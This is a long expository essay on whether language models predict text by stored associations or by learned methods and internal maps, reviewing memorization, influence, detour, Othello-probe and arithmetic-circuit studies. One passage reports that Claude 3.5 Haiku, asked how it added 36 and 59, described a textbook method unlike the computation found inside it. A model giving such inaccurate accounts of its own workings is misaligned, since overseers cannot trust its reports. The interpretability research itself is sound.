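A counting rule can predict much of the text that people write. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs anywhere in a huge collection of text, and predicts whatever followed it there. The program uses an index that sorts every position in the collection by the words that come next, so that all the occurrences of a phrase sit side by side. With a collection of 360 billion tokens, the rule correctly predicted 47% of the tokens in new documents, most of them written by people. When it found a matching run of 15 or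 more tokens, it was right more than 75% of the time.

| What the rule had to match | Rule | Chosen in advance? | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's-story model | Best of 378 rules | No | 79% |
| Children's-story model | Longest run, up to 7 tokens | Yes | 57% |
| Wikipedia model | Best of 378 rules | No | 68% |
| Wikipedia model | Longest run, up to 7 tokens | Yes | 44% |
| Human-written text | Longest run of any length | Yes | 47% |
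| Human-written text | 5-gram rule | Yes | 29% |

The rows use different texts, so small differences between them mean little. The 47% does not show that human authors choose half their words by looking up what usually comes next, and the models' figures do not show that models choose words this way either. The rule is also far from a short explanation, since its full index covers 5 trillion tokens and contains at least 2 quadrillion different word sequences.

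### Searching for copies

If the most literal form of the frequency claim were true, long stretches of a model's output should appear word for word in its training text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) checked this in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* by counting how many outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training text. They used three models whose developers have published all the training text. The largest was OLMo 3, with 32 billion weights and about 6 trillion tokens of training text.

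| Prompt | Outputs with a copied run of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentence resembling the training text | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% |

OLMo 3 had the highest figure. Without a prompt, it mostly reproduced coding exercises and other code. The models rarely copied long passages when given an ordinary sentence to continue.

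Shorter matches are common but hard to interpret. After ordinary prompts, the longest copied run in an output averaged 13 to 18 tokens. But the prompts themselves shared runs of about 7 tokens with the training text, even though the full sentences did not appear in it. The outputs were also longer than the prompts, which gave them more chances to match. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, so chatbots may copy more or less.

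A model could also reuse a passage in different words, which an exact search would miss. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) therefore compared meanings in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*. They scored how similar a model's output was to its training text, then adjusted the score for how similar new human-written text was to the same training text. When the small SmolLM models continued a human document, their text was about as close to the training text as the human writing was. Text from the newer SmolLM2 models was slightly closer. Both families were less original when they had nothing to continue, and training them to follow instructions made them more original. These models had at most 1.7 billion weights, but human writing isn't entirely new either, so comparing output with it is a sensible standard for larger models too.

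### Pages with answers and pages with methods

Finding a match in the training text doesn't show that the model relied on it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) gives this warning about its own search tool, which highlights the parts of an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in its training text. In one example, the model correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the training text contained one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. A student who had seen that line in a textbook would write it too. The difficult part is realizing that the problem calls for this calculation, and the match doesn't explain how the model did that.

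In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tried to measure directly how much models rely on individual training documents. For each answer, they estimated how much its probability would change if training had given a particular document slightly more weight. They did this for 5 million documents and two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

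They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| Questions | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Mathematical | 7.4% | 0% |

For mathematical questions, the influential documents often contained a method instead. Many of those for questions about the slope of a line gave the formula

(y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁)

or a piece of code that computes it. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, whereas documents that helped with one fact mostly did not help with another. The formula covers every pair of points, much as the map in the grid example covers every start and goal.

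The main weakness is that Ruis and colleagues could examine only a sample of the training text. The models might have relied on rare documents outside it that contained the answers. However, the sample did include documents with worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and these were not among the most influential. A second weakness is that the questions were easy and the models usually got them right. Within these limits, the results favor the frequency claim for some facts and count against it for simple mathematics. The models depended on their training text in both cases, so a version of the association claim could still be true if associations can link a kind of problem to a method for solving it.

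### When familiar wording wins

The frequency claim does better with Roitblat's question about a kilogram of feathers and a pound of lead, which ChatGPT answered as if it were the familiar riddle. Roitblat's web searches found the pound-for-pound wordings on thousands of pages, but only seven pages that compared a kilogram with a kilogram. If a model's answer depends on the nearest common wording, we should expect it to answer "the same."

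*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) produced such mistakes on purpose by changing famous puzzles slightly so that the solution became trivial. For a puzzle about 100 lockers, Google's Gemini gave the original answer, 10, to both versions. However, the instructions told the puzzle writers to check that large models still made the mistake on each altered puzzle, and to try again if the models didn't. The collection therefore shows that such mistakes happen, but a high error rate on it is weak evidence of how often they happen elsewhere.

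Models from 2026 can often handle a change to a familiar puzzle. *GIM* (2026) includes a version of the river crossing with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. The traveler weighs 60 kilograms, the raft holds 70, the wolf and the goat weigh 10 each, and the cabbage weighs 1. A 1-kilogram dove provides 5 kilograms of lift when held. The usual puzzle takes seven crossings, but this one takes three. The traveler crosses with the goat, the cabbage and the dove, returns with the cabbage and the dove, and then brings the wolf across with both of them. A model that followed the familiar wording would have answered seven. Four leading models from the first half of 2026, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, averaged 80% of the available credit. That figure includes partial credit, so it isn't the share of correct answers.

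Researchers need to compare each altered puzzle with its original to find out whether the familiar wording causes a mistake. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) does this with 30 pairs, which it gives to both people and models. In one familiar riddle, six people each take one of six eggs from a basket, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person takes the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version, only five people take an egg, so one is simply left over. A respondent who gives the trick answer to both versions has followed the wording. The comparison with people matters because they make such mistakes too, as with the question about Moses and the Ark. Grzankowski and colleagues note that the models that often answered "two" to that question were early or smaller ones.

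Models also tend to do worse on rare versions of a task, which Ruis and colleagues describe as a common finding of studies that question how well models reason. But a model that has learned a method can still show a drop in accuracy, just as people add less reliably in base eight than in base ten. The size of the drop is more informative. If a model got 99% of common three-digit sums right and 90% of sums that appear nowhere in its training text, frequency would clearly affect its accuracy. Yet a model that had only stored answers would have to guess the unfamiliar sums, and would almost never get them right.

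### Theorems nobody had proved

An open mathematical problem is an extreme case of a rare task, because no correct solution has been published. Chomsky used people's ability to prove new theorems as an example of behavior that a record of practice doesn't predict. In December 2026, AI models settled two famous open problems.

One was the invariant subspace problem. A rotation around a vertical axis moves most points in a room but keeps every point of the axis on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable complex Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions keeps some closed subspace within itself, apart from the zero point and the whole space. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) reports that Anthropic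 posted a five-page paper on December 2, signed by its model Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace, so the answer is no. The company's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

The other was the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved it in six papers dated December 4. The papers construct spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and the main result has a proof in the proof-checking language Lean.

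The models could not have copied these proofs from a known solution. A defender of the frequency claim can answer that every individual step was familiar, and many probably were. For example, the mathematician Per Enflo had constructed operators without invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces decades earlier, and training text that covered mathematics would very likely have included that work.

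Even familiar steps have to be put together in the right order. If a proof takes 50 steps and there are ten familiar moves to choose from at each one, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. A computer that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10³⁵. These numbers are only an illustration, since real problems may have many proofs and a search can abandon bad routes early. But they show why a proof checker alone is not enough to find a proof. The model has to be good at choosing steps that lead toward one, in a situation that its training text does not contain.

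This is strong evidence against the frequency claim as a complete account of what these models can do. If new theorems count against explaining people by trained responses to familiar stimuli, they count against explaining these models that way too. The theorems are much weaker evidence about mechanism. A finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed before it, or whether the model found the key idea by analogy, systematic search or some other way. All of these are compatible with richer learned associations. Success in mathematics also doesn't guarantee that the same model will read an altered riddle carefully.

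### Naming the stimulus in advance

Skinner's explanations were hard to test partly because nobody had a full record of what a speaker had heard and which remarks other people had rewarded. The training text of a fully open model such as OLMo is available, and Liu and colleagues can search 4.6 trillion tokens of it for matches to an answer in about 4.5 seconds. Someone who thinks wording controls a model's answers can therefore name the "stimulus" before asking the question.

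Before asking a model about a ton of feathers and a pound of lead, for example, we can count how often each wording of the riddle occurs in the training text and which answer usually follows it. We also have to decide which questions count as similar, such as any that differ from a common riddle only in units or amounts. We can then predict the answer from this record, and the model's reply can prove the prediction wrong.

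The definition of "similar" has to stay fixed, because a defender could otherwise keep widening it until some document fits. Exact matching is clearly defined but misses altered copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that when a program's variables had been renamed, OLMoTrace, which looks for exact matches, was much worse than a rival method at identifying the source of passages longer than 15 tokens. A measure of similarity in meaning, such as the one Davydov and colleagues used, can find disguised copies, but researchers have to choose a threshold before they see the model's answer.

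Outsiders can't run this test on Claude, GPT or Gemini, because the companies have not released the full training text. When outsiders explain an answer from one of these models by saying that it must have been trained on something similar, they are often, like Skinner, appealing to a history they can't examine, although the company could check.

Even a correct prediction does not show whether a particular document was responsible. The direct test is to remove the document and train the model again, which is far too expensive for every answer of a large model. Ruis and colleagues ran this test on a smaller scale, with the examples used to adapt a 7-billion-weight model to reasoning and reading tasks. When they retrained the model without the examples their method had ranked as most influential, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number at random.

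## Shortcut, detour and latent learning tests on language models

Psychologists in Tolman's time changed the problem after training to try to tell whether a rat had learned a habit or a map of the maze. They blocked the usual path, moved the start or made a well-fed rat hungry. Researchers can run the same kind of test on neural networks, and they can also control all the training data, so they know whether a test case is new.

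Many of these experiments train small networks with a language model's architecture from scratch, using routes or invented facts instead of ordinary text. This makes the results easier to interpret, but a failure in such a network may not carry over to a model trained on trillions of tokens.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks built like GPT-2 to give directions in Manhattan. Each training example listed a pickup point, a destination and the turns between them as compass directions. The networks never received a map of the 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after small random changes to the street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks.

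For pickup and destination pairs absent from training, the networks gave a valid route 96–99% of the time. The first network found the shortest route in 97% of cases. It could not have done this by memorizing whole routes, because it had trained on at most 2.9 million of the roughly 21 million possible pairs. But many new routes share long stretches with trained ones.

The experimenters then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, and the network had to continue from there. They always left a way to reach the destination.

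| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The figures are the share of routes that were valid from start to finish. The first network's training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so with detours at 1% of turns, about two-thirds of its test routes should have had no detour. It completed 69% of all test routes, which suggests it rarely recovered from even one detour.

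Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the networks allowed the same continuations for two rides that had reached the same intersection by different streets and had the same destination, as they should. A perfect map would score 1 on this test. The shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. The team then reconstructed a map from the random-walk network's routes, adding a false street only where a route could not fit the real ones. The reconstructed map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. A map reconstructed from real routes with errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan.

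A test that only checked whether each turn was legal would have missed these problems, since almost every turn the networks chose was legal. Vafa and colleagues compare this to a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 spaces high. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because the columns are hardly ever full.

### Efficient trips and wandering ones

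The random-walk network had far more training routes than the others, but quantity alone probably doesn't explain its success, since the second network had ten times as many routes as the first and did no better. Random walks also contain the kind of odd turn that a detour forces, so the test was closer to the random-walk network's training data. The same team found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. When the team forced unusual moves, a network trained on artificially generated games still played legally almost every time, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

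In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 networks on simple grids. The network that learned from random exploration developed a map-like record of the grid, while those trained to find the best route still relied on the sequence of directions.

These results fit Tolman's account of narrow maps surprisingly well. He thought strong motivation and too much repetition of one path would produce a strip map, and a network trained only on efficient trips gets little information about what lies beside them. Similarly, Dudchenko and Grieves's rats took a shortcut only if they had explored it beforehand. The shortest-route network handled millions of possible trips but could not leave the best route, so a narrow map describes what it learned better than a list of responses does.

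Later networks did better on detours. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) used the same random walks but trained networks on them for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. With random detours at 75% of turns, a standard network completed 85% of its routes, and a network that also learned to predict its own next internal state completed 95%. On a test of whether they treated the same place as the same, the networks scored 0.65 and 0.71 respectively, so neither was close to perfect.

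Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the original random-walk network. They found an accurate map of Manhattan and traced most of the errors to the network losing track of its position on that map. They also found that the test was harder than it looked. In the trips used to draw the implied map, the destination was typically 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training. The network was most likely to lose track of its position when it had already made 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such positions made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the test.

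For this network, Vafa and colleagues were wrong to infer an incoherent map from incoherent routes. Their practical finding still holds, because a network that has a good map but loses track of its position will also give bad directions.

### Planning from a description

The taxi networks learned one city during training, but a language model can also read a description of a new place in its prompt. CogEval, by Momennejad and colleagues (2023), was an early test of this. They gave eight models, including GPT-4, planning problems based on experiments with people. The models solved some simple ones, but they also invented connections and went in loops. The paper's title ends with "No emergent planning", which was fair for those models, but the results are little evidence about the ones available in 2026.

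In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in GPT-4 using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed, and it scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test of consistency.

Newer models can combine some relations that a prompt states only separately. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 openly available models pairs of statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", then asked how Alice and Carol were related. They tested 14 settings in all, including ages and biological interactions. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Those with more than about ten billion weights answered reliably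 in most settings, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so familiar facts about Alice can't explain the result. However, each question involved only two links, far fewer than a route through a maze requires.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a longer problem. The map is a square with five streets leading away from it, each with several numbered stops and no side streets. The network receives a shuffled list of the links between stops and the number of the stop at the end of one street, and has to write the path from the square to that stop. This should still be easy, because the network can start at the goal and trace the links back. But networks trained by next-token prediction failed on new maps of the same kind they had trained on. They picked a street at random and followed it to its end, so with five streets they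 were right about one time in five.

The cause was their training. When the network learns to predict the third stop, the training program has already supplied the correct second one, and only one link leads onward from there. The network can therefore learn almost the whole answer by copying links from the list, without using the goal. Only the first stop requires looking ahead, and once the network can copy the others, they no longer help it learn to look ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

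Other training methods can solve the same problem. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a network that also learned the order of upcoming tokens made no errors on a graph with five streets, while the standard network did. Teoh and colleagues' method was nearly 100% accurate on graphs with up to seven streets. The original failure therefore shows a limit of one kind of training, and only for networks that must name the first stop immediately. A model that can write down its reasoning could first trace the path back from the goal, one easy step at a time.

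### Routes assembled from single links

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, turned the same puzzle into a test of memory. They trained a network on one fixed graph with as many as 50,000 nodes, instead of putting a new graph in each prompt. The network learned every link separately. It also learned the first step toward 75% of the possible goals, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

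On some of these graphs, the network chose the correct first street for 100% of the untrained goals. If it had stored only a list of links, it would have had to trace up to ten of them back from the goal without writing anything down. That is very hard to learn when training scores only the first step. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the network had given stops on the same street similar internal representations, so it could pick the first stop whose representation best matched the goal's without going through the links between them. The same grouping appeared when they trained a network only on single links.

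*Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025) gives a second example, in which a network trained on routes of three to five links correctly predicted some routes of more than ten.

These networks have what Tolman called a cognitive map. They are also associative, since they learned the map from pairs of neighboring stops. But every link they used had appeared in training, and for the large graphs, the researchers had to include each link in both directions.

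### Facts that work in one direction

Training in both directions matters because of a weakness called the reversal curse. A network that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" may correctly answer "Who did Plato teach?" but fail on "Who taught Aristotle?"

This happens because next-token training on "Plato taught Aristotle" makes "Aristotle" more likely after "Plato taught", but doesn't make "Plato" more likely after a question about Aristotle's teacher. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified network trained in one direction gives the correct reverse answer no advantage over the wrong ones. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in the two directions, and concluded that the problem is not a failure to understand inverse relations.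 People have a milder version of the problem when they try to recite the alphabet backward.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, argue that the reversal curse is one case of a wider failure, in which networks learn information mainly for the task at hand and often cannot use it later for a different task. Their experiments make it unlikely that the networks fail because they don't know how to do the new task.

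In one experiment, they trained a network on 20,000 invented facts and the reversals of all but 200 of them. Its accuracy on the missing 200 was close to zero, although its training included 19,800 other reversals and it could reverse a fact given in its prompt. In another, the network learned 4,096 codes, each with its own replacements for 40 symbols. For some codes, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a coded message during training. The network could reproduce these definitions, and could use them when they were in the prompt. Without the definition in the prompt, it again scored close to zero on messages made up of those symbols.

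The third experiment was closer to Tolman's. A network learned to navigate mazes that each contained 20 objects. Fifteen served as goals during training, and the network only passed the other five on its way to a goal. When one of those five became the goal, the network did much worse than it did on the trained goals.

Putting the relevant text back into the prompt almost solved the problem for codes and reversals. Records of earlier trips also helped in the mazes, but the network still did much worse on untrained goals than on trained ones. However, the researchers had chosen useful records for the network, so it did not have to find them itself. It also needed practice at using such records. When no training texts contained both a fact and its reversal, the network answered only about 12% of the held-out reversals correctly, even with the right text in its prompt.

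This is the best evidence so far that a network can store information much as a stimulus-response theory would predict, tied to the question used in training. But the network could also reverse a new fact in the prompt, which a pure list of responses could not do. Lampinen and colleagues also found exceptions. When similar things shared many properties, as birds do, the network inferred missing facts fairly well without any reminder.

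Current chatbots can often search for documents, and finding the right page gives them some of the benefit of a reminder. Large collections of text also tend to include famous facts in both directions, so a correct answer about Aristotle's teacher shows very little about whether a model can reverse a fact it has seen in only one direction. To test a new model for the reversal curse, researchers have to teach it facts that are not in its training text.

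*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports a more positive result. Qwen and LLaMA models practiced mathematics and computer tasks first without rewards and then with them, and improved more than models rewarded throughout. Blodgett's experiment used a similar schedule, but his rats hardly improved during the unrewarded stage. The models did, and learning that shows immediately is not latent in the original sense. The result also concerns general skill at a task, so it doesn't contradict the finding that networks struggle to use a particular fact for a new purpose.

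### Would a rat pass?

Lampinen and colleagues call latent learning a key gap between natural and artificial intelligence, but the rats had easier problems. In Spence and Lippitt's Y-maze, each rat had already run to the food side and the water side 14 times, and the test was a single choice between left and right. The network in the maze experiment had to find a whole route to an object that had never been a goal. The reversal tests required only one fact, though, and models scored near zero on them, clearly worse than the rats, most of which chose correctly.

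Researchers have held networks to a much stricter standard than rats in shortcut and detour tests. One illegal turn makes a taxi route invalid, so a network that made legal turns 99.5% of the time would complete only 82% of 40-turn routes. The sunburst rats could try several paths before their choice counted, and according to Duvelle and Grieves, all of them went to the blocked path first. Tolman's team still concluded that the rats that ended up on path 6 knew where the food was. The random-walk taxi network easily meets that standard.

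Most rats would fail the stricter standard. A map drawn from the choices of Gentry's rats in the 1948 maze would put the food on the wrong side of the table. Yet recordings from rats' brains show an internal record of places. Muir and Taube's rats kept an accurate sense of direction but rarely took the shortcut, much as the taxi network had an accurate map but still gave impossible directions. Failing a detour or shortcut test is therefore weak evidence that an animal or network lacks a map, although it is good evidence of what it will do on similar trips.

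The networks have also never been tested on the hardest part of the sunburst test, which was to choose a path that no rat had walked before. The taxi detours use streets that appeared in training, and the graph experiments use links that appeared in training. Both are closer to Tolman and Honzik's maze, where the rats already knew all three paths and most took the third when a barrier blocked the other two.

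A fairer equivalent would remove one Manhattan street from every training route and then force the taxi to drive along it. A network that had learned only which intersections are linked could not tell which intersection the taxi had reached. If it had also learned distances and directions, it should be able to work this out and give a valid route from there.

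## Evidence from inside the network

Tolman and Chomsky inferred internal structure from behavior because neither could observe it. Recordings of place cells gave more direct evidence about rats, but only long after the original argument. Researchers can record every number a neural network computes, change any of them and run the same input again.

Access to a network's internals helps with a problem that behavior alone can't solve. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses as well as an adult, but only because a large team has stored a good reply to anything a person might say to it. According to Millière and Buckner, most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. We could not tell from its conversation that it was only looking up replies, but we could find out by examining how it worked.

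### Reading a state and changing it

As a network processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate program that predicts a fact from that list. Suppose a network processes the moves of a board game, and we want to know whether its activations record what is on a particular square. We run the network on thousands of games, save the activations after each move and label them with what was on the square. We then train the probe to predict the label from the activations and test it on new games. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer.

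An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A car's fuel gauge shows how much fuel is in the tank, but moving the needle by hand doesn't affect the engine. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations so that the probe gives a false reading, let the network finish its computation, and check whether its output fits the false reading.

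### A network that plays Othello

The best-known example uses the board game Othello. Each move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change color. A disc can change color many times, so a list of moves does not directly show whose disc is on each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network with a language model's architecture on 20 million random legal games of Othello. Each game was a list of the squares played, up to 60, and the network learned to predict the next one. It was never given the rules or a picture of the board. In new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, the team picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without the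 games that began with it. That network's error rate was still 0.02% in games that were not in its training data.

The team then trained a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for probes of an untrained network.

For the intervention, the researchers adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. Changing a disc changes which moves are legal, so they could work out beforehand which moves the network should predict if it was using the board. If the altered board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

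| Altered board | Average errors without intervention | Average errors with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Could arise in a real game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Could never arise in a real game | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means an average of 0.12 is about one wrong move in every 17 positions. The second row is stronger evidence because no legal game leads to those boards, so counts of what followed similar games give no reason to expect the right moves. If the network uses an internal board, we can predict exactly which moves should be on the list.

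### Whether the probe worked out the board

The researchers gave these probes a hidden layer because linear probes were wrong about more than 20% of squares. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, with a hidden layer, the probe itself might have computed the state of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that the network, which predicts moves for both players in turn, records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty".

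The difference comes from the same kind of problem that the Rescorla-Wagner rule had with the tone and the light. A disc is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and no sum of separate scores for the owner and the turn can express that combination. The earlier probes therefore did some computation of their own, but probably little more than translating the network's record into colors. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

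A high score can be misleading if most of the answer can be predicted from the input. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a program on a summary of which player had placed a disc on each square and when, with no color changes worked out. The program was right about 80% of the time, more often than the linear black-and-white probe, so that probe's score was no evidence that the network kept track of the changes.

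For "mine" and "yours", the summary gave 81% and the linear probe 98.6%. Garg measures what a probe adds as

(probe accuracy − baseline accuracy) / (1 − baseline accuracy)

which here is a little over 90% of the possible improvement. The Othello result survives this check, but some other well-known results do not. Probes that read a user's age, gender, education or social status from the activations of the chatbot Llama-2-Chat were right 94–98% of the time. A program that used only the words and letter sequences in the conversations was right 92–98% of the time.

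Newer experiments suggest that the internal board can work across different sets of rules and tokens. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on two games at once. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing color. They could change the network's moves in this variant almost as well with probes trained on the standard game as with probes trained on the variant itself.

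In another pairing, the second game was ordinary Othello with the square names scrambled. Chawla and colleagues found one fixed rotation of the activations that converted the internal states for the first game into those for the second. When they applied it partway through the computation, the network predicted the right moves under the scrambled names. Stored token sequences can't easily explain this, because the same game is a different sequence under each set of names.

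In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello. When trained on all the random games, each model made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, but this rose to 3–6% when it had to produce two moves in a row. The models' internal states also matched one another closely, which Yuan and Søgaard consider stronger evidence for an internal board than the probe results. However, they compared the final layers, which might match because the models had all found the same legal moves.

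### How much of the play the board explains

Nanda and colleagues found that the internal board "does not explain the entire model". If the network always computed the board before the legal moves, the board should be correct in an earlier layer than the moves. From about the thirtieth move onward, the moves were often correct before the board was. Late in a game, an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict legal moves. Yet altering the internal board in late positions still changed the predicted moves, so the network seems to use the board alongside any such rule.

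Researchers who later examined the network in detail found that it works out the board from many separate rules, each covering a small area. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such "bags of heuristics" with a coherent world model. But a network that uses such rules can still have a record of the board. If 64 assistants each tracked one square by their own rules, their notes together would describe the whole board. One faulty rule could, however, cause mistakes in a particular kind of position while the rest of the board remained correct.

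Vafa and colleagues' own experiments raise a more serious objection. They gave trained networks a small amount of data for new tasks in which the answer depended only on the board. A network that used the board as a general record of the game should have given the same answer for any two games that led to the same board. When tested for this, a network with a language model's architecture scored 0.70 out of 1, while one with no Othello training scored 0.71.

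Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to report the board directly. When a reported board was wrong, it often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. They conclude that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to find legal moves.

This can be compatible with probes being right about almost every square. A probe trained on many labeled positions shows what someone can read from the activations, while the new tasks show what a network uses when it has few examples. A network could keep an accurate board for choosing legal moves and still not readily use it for anything else. In the latent learning tests, networks similarly had stored a fact but could not use it for a new purpose.

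The same paper describes a clearer failure in a network that predicted planets' orbits almost perfectly after training on their positions. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers implied a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. Its accurate orbit predictions were therefore poor evidence that it had learned Newton's law.

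### How a model adds 36 and 59

The Othello network is tiny and learned only one game, but arithmetic provides an example from full language models. In an unusual concession to behaviorists, Chomsky allowed that simple conditioning might explain why someone says "four" in reply to "two plus two". Similarly, a model could have memorized that 36 + 59 is 95, so the correct answer does not show how the model got it.

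In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel pathways. One estimated the answer at about 92, and the other worked out its last digit. In the second pathway, a feature, or pattern of activity, for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated another feature for sums ending in 5. Together the two pathways gave 95.

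This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, only 95 fits. Neither pathway has to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the textbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, rather than the method they had found inside it.

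*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found a similar patchwork in other language models. Many of the important neurons responded to a simple numerical pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and made answers that fit the pattern more probable. No single neuron determined the answer, but their combined effect usually favored the correct answer most. The paper concluded that the models relied on a "bag of heuristics" instead of memorized answers or a general method.

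A lookup table needs separate entries for 36 + 59 and 46 + 29, but one rule gives the last digit of both: if the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9, the sum ends in 5. For whole numbers from 0 to 99, that rule applies to 100 sums, and 100 such rules cover the last digit of every sum. A model with rules like these, each giving part of the answer, can therefore correctly answer sums that were not in its training data, which a lookup table cannot do.

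The school method works one column at a time. As Roitblat points out, a third-grader who follows it can add numbers of any length. Partial rules don't guarantee this. In the example, the estimate has to be accurate to within about five. It would have to be just as close for two seven-digit numbers, which means getting almost the whole sum right. We should therefore expect a model that relies on these rules to do well on new short sums and worse on long ones, at least when it has to answer immediately. If it can write out its steps, it may be able to follow the school method.

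The two methods should also produce different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 will answer 85, while a model with a poor estimate but the correct last digit could answer 85 or 105.

Roitblat suggests that larger models may add three-digit numbers better because they have memorized more examples. Another possibility is that they have learned partial rules, and overall accuracy isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

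### When cognitive explanations are empty

Chomsky's complaint about Skinner's loose terms can also apply to cognitive explanations. Suppose a model solves a hard puzzle and someone says it understood the problem. It then fails an easier puzzle, and the person says it understood but the wording distracted it. If the answers are the only evidence for the understanding and the distraction, this explanation would fit any result. "It has a world model" is just as empty if it means only that the model's answers are usually right.

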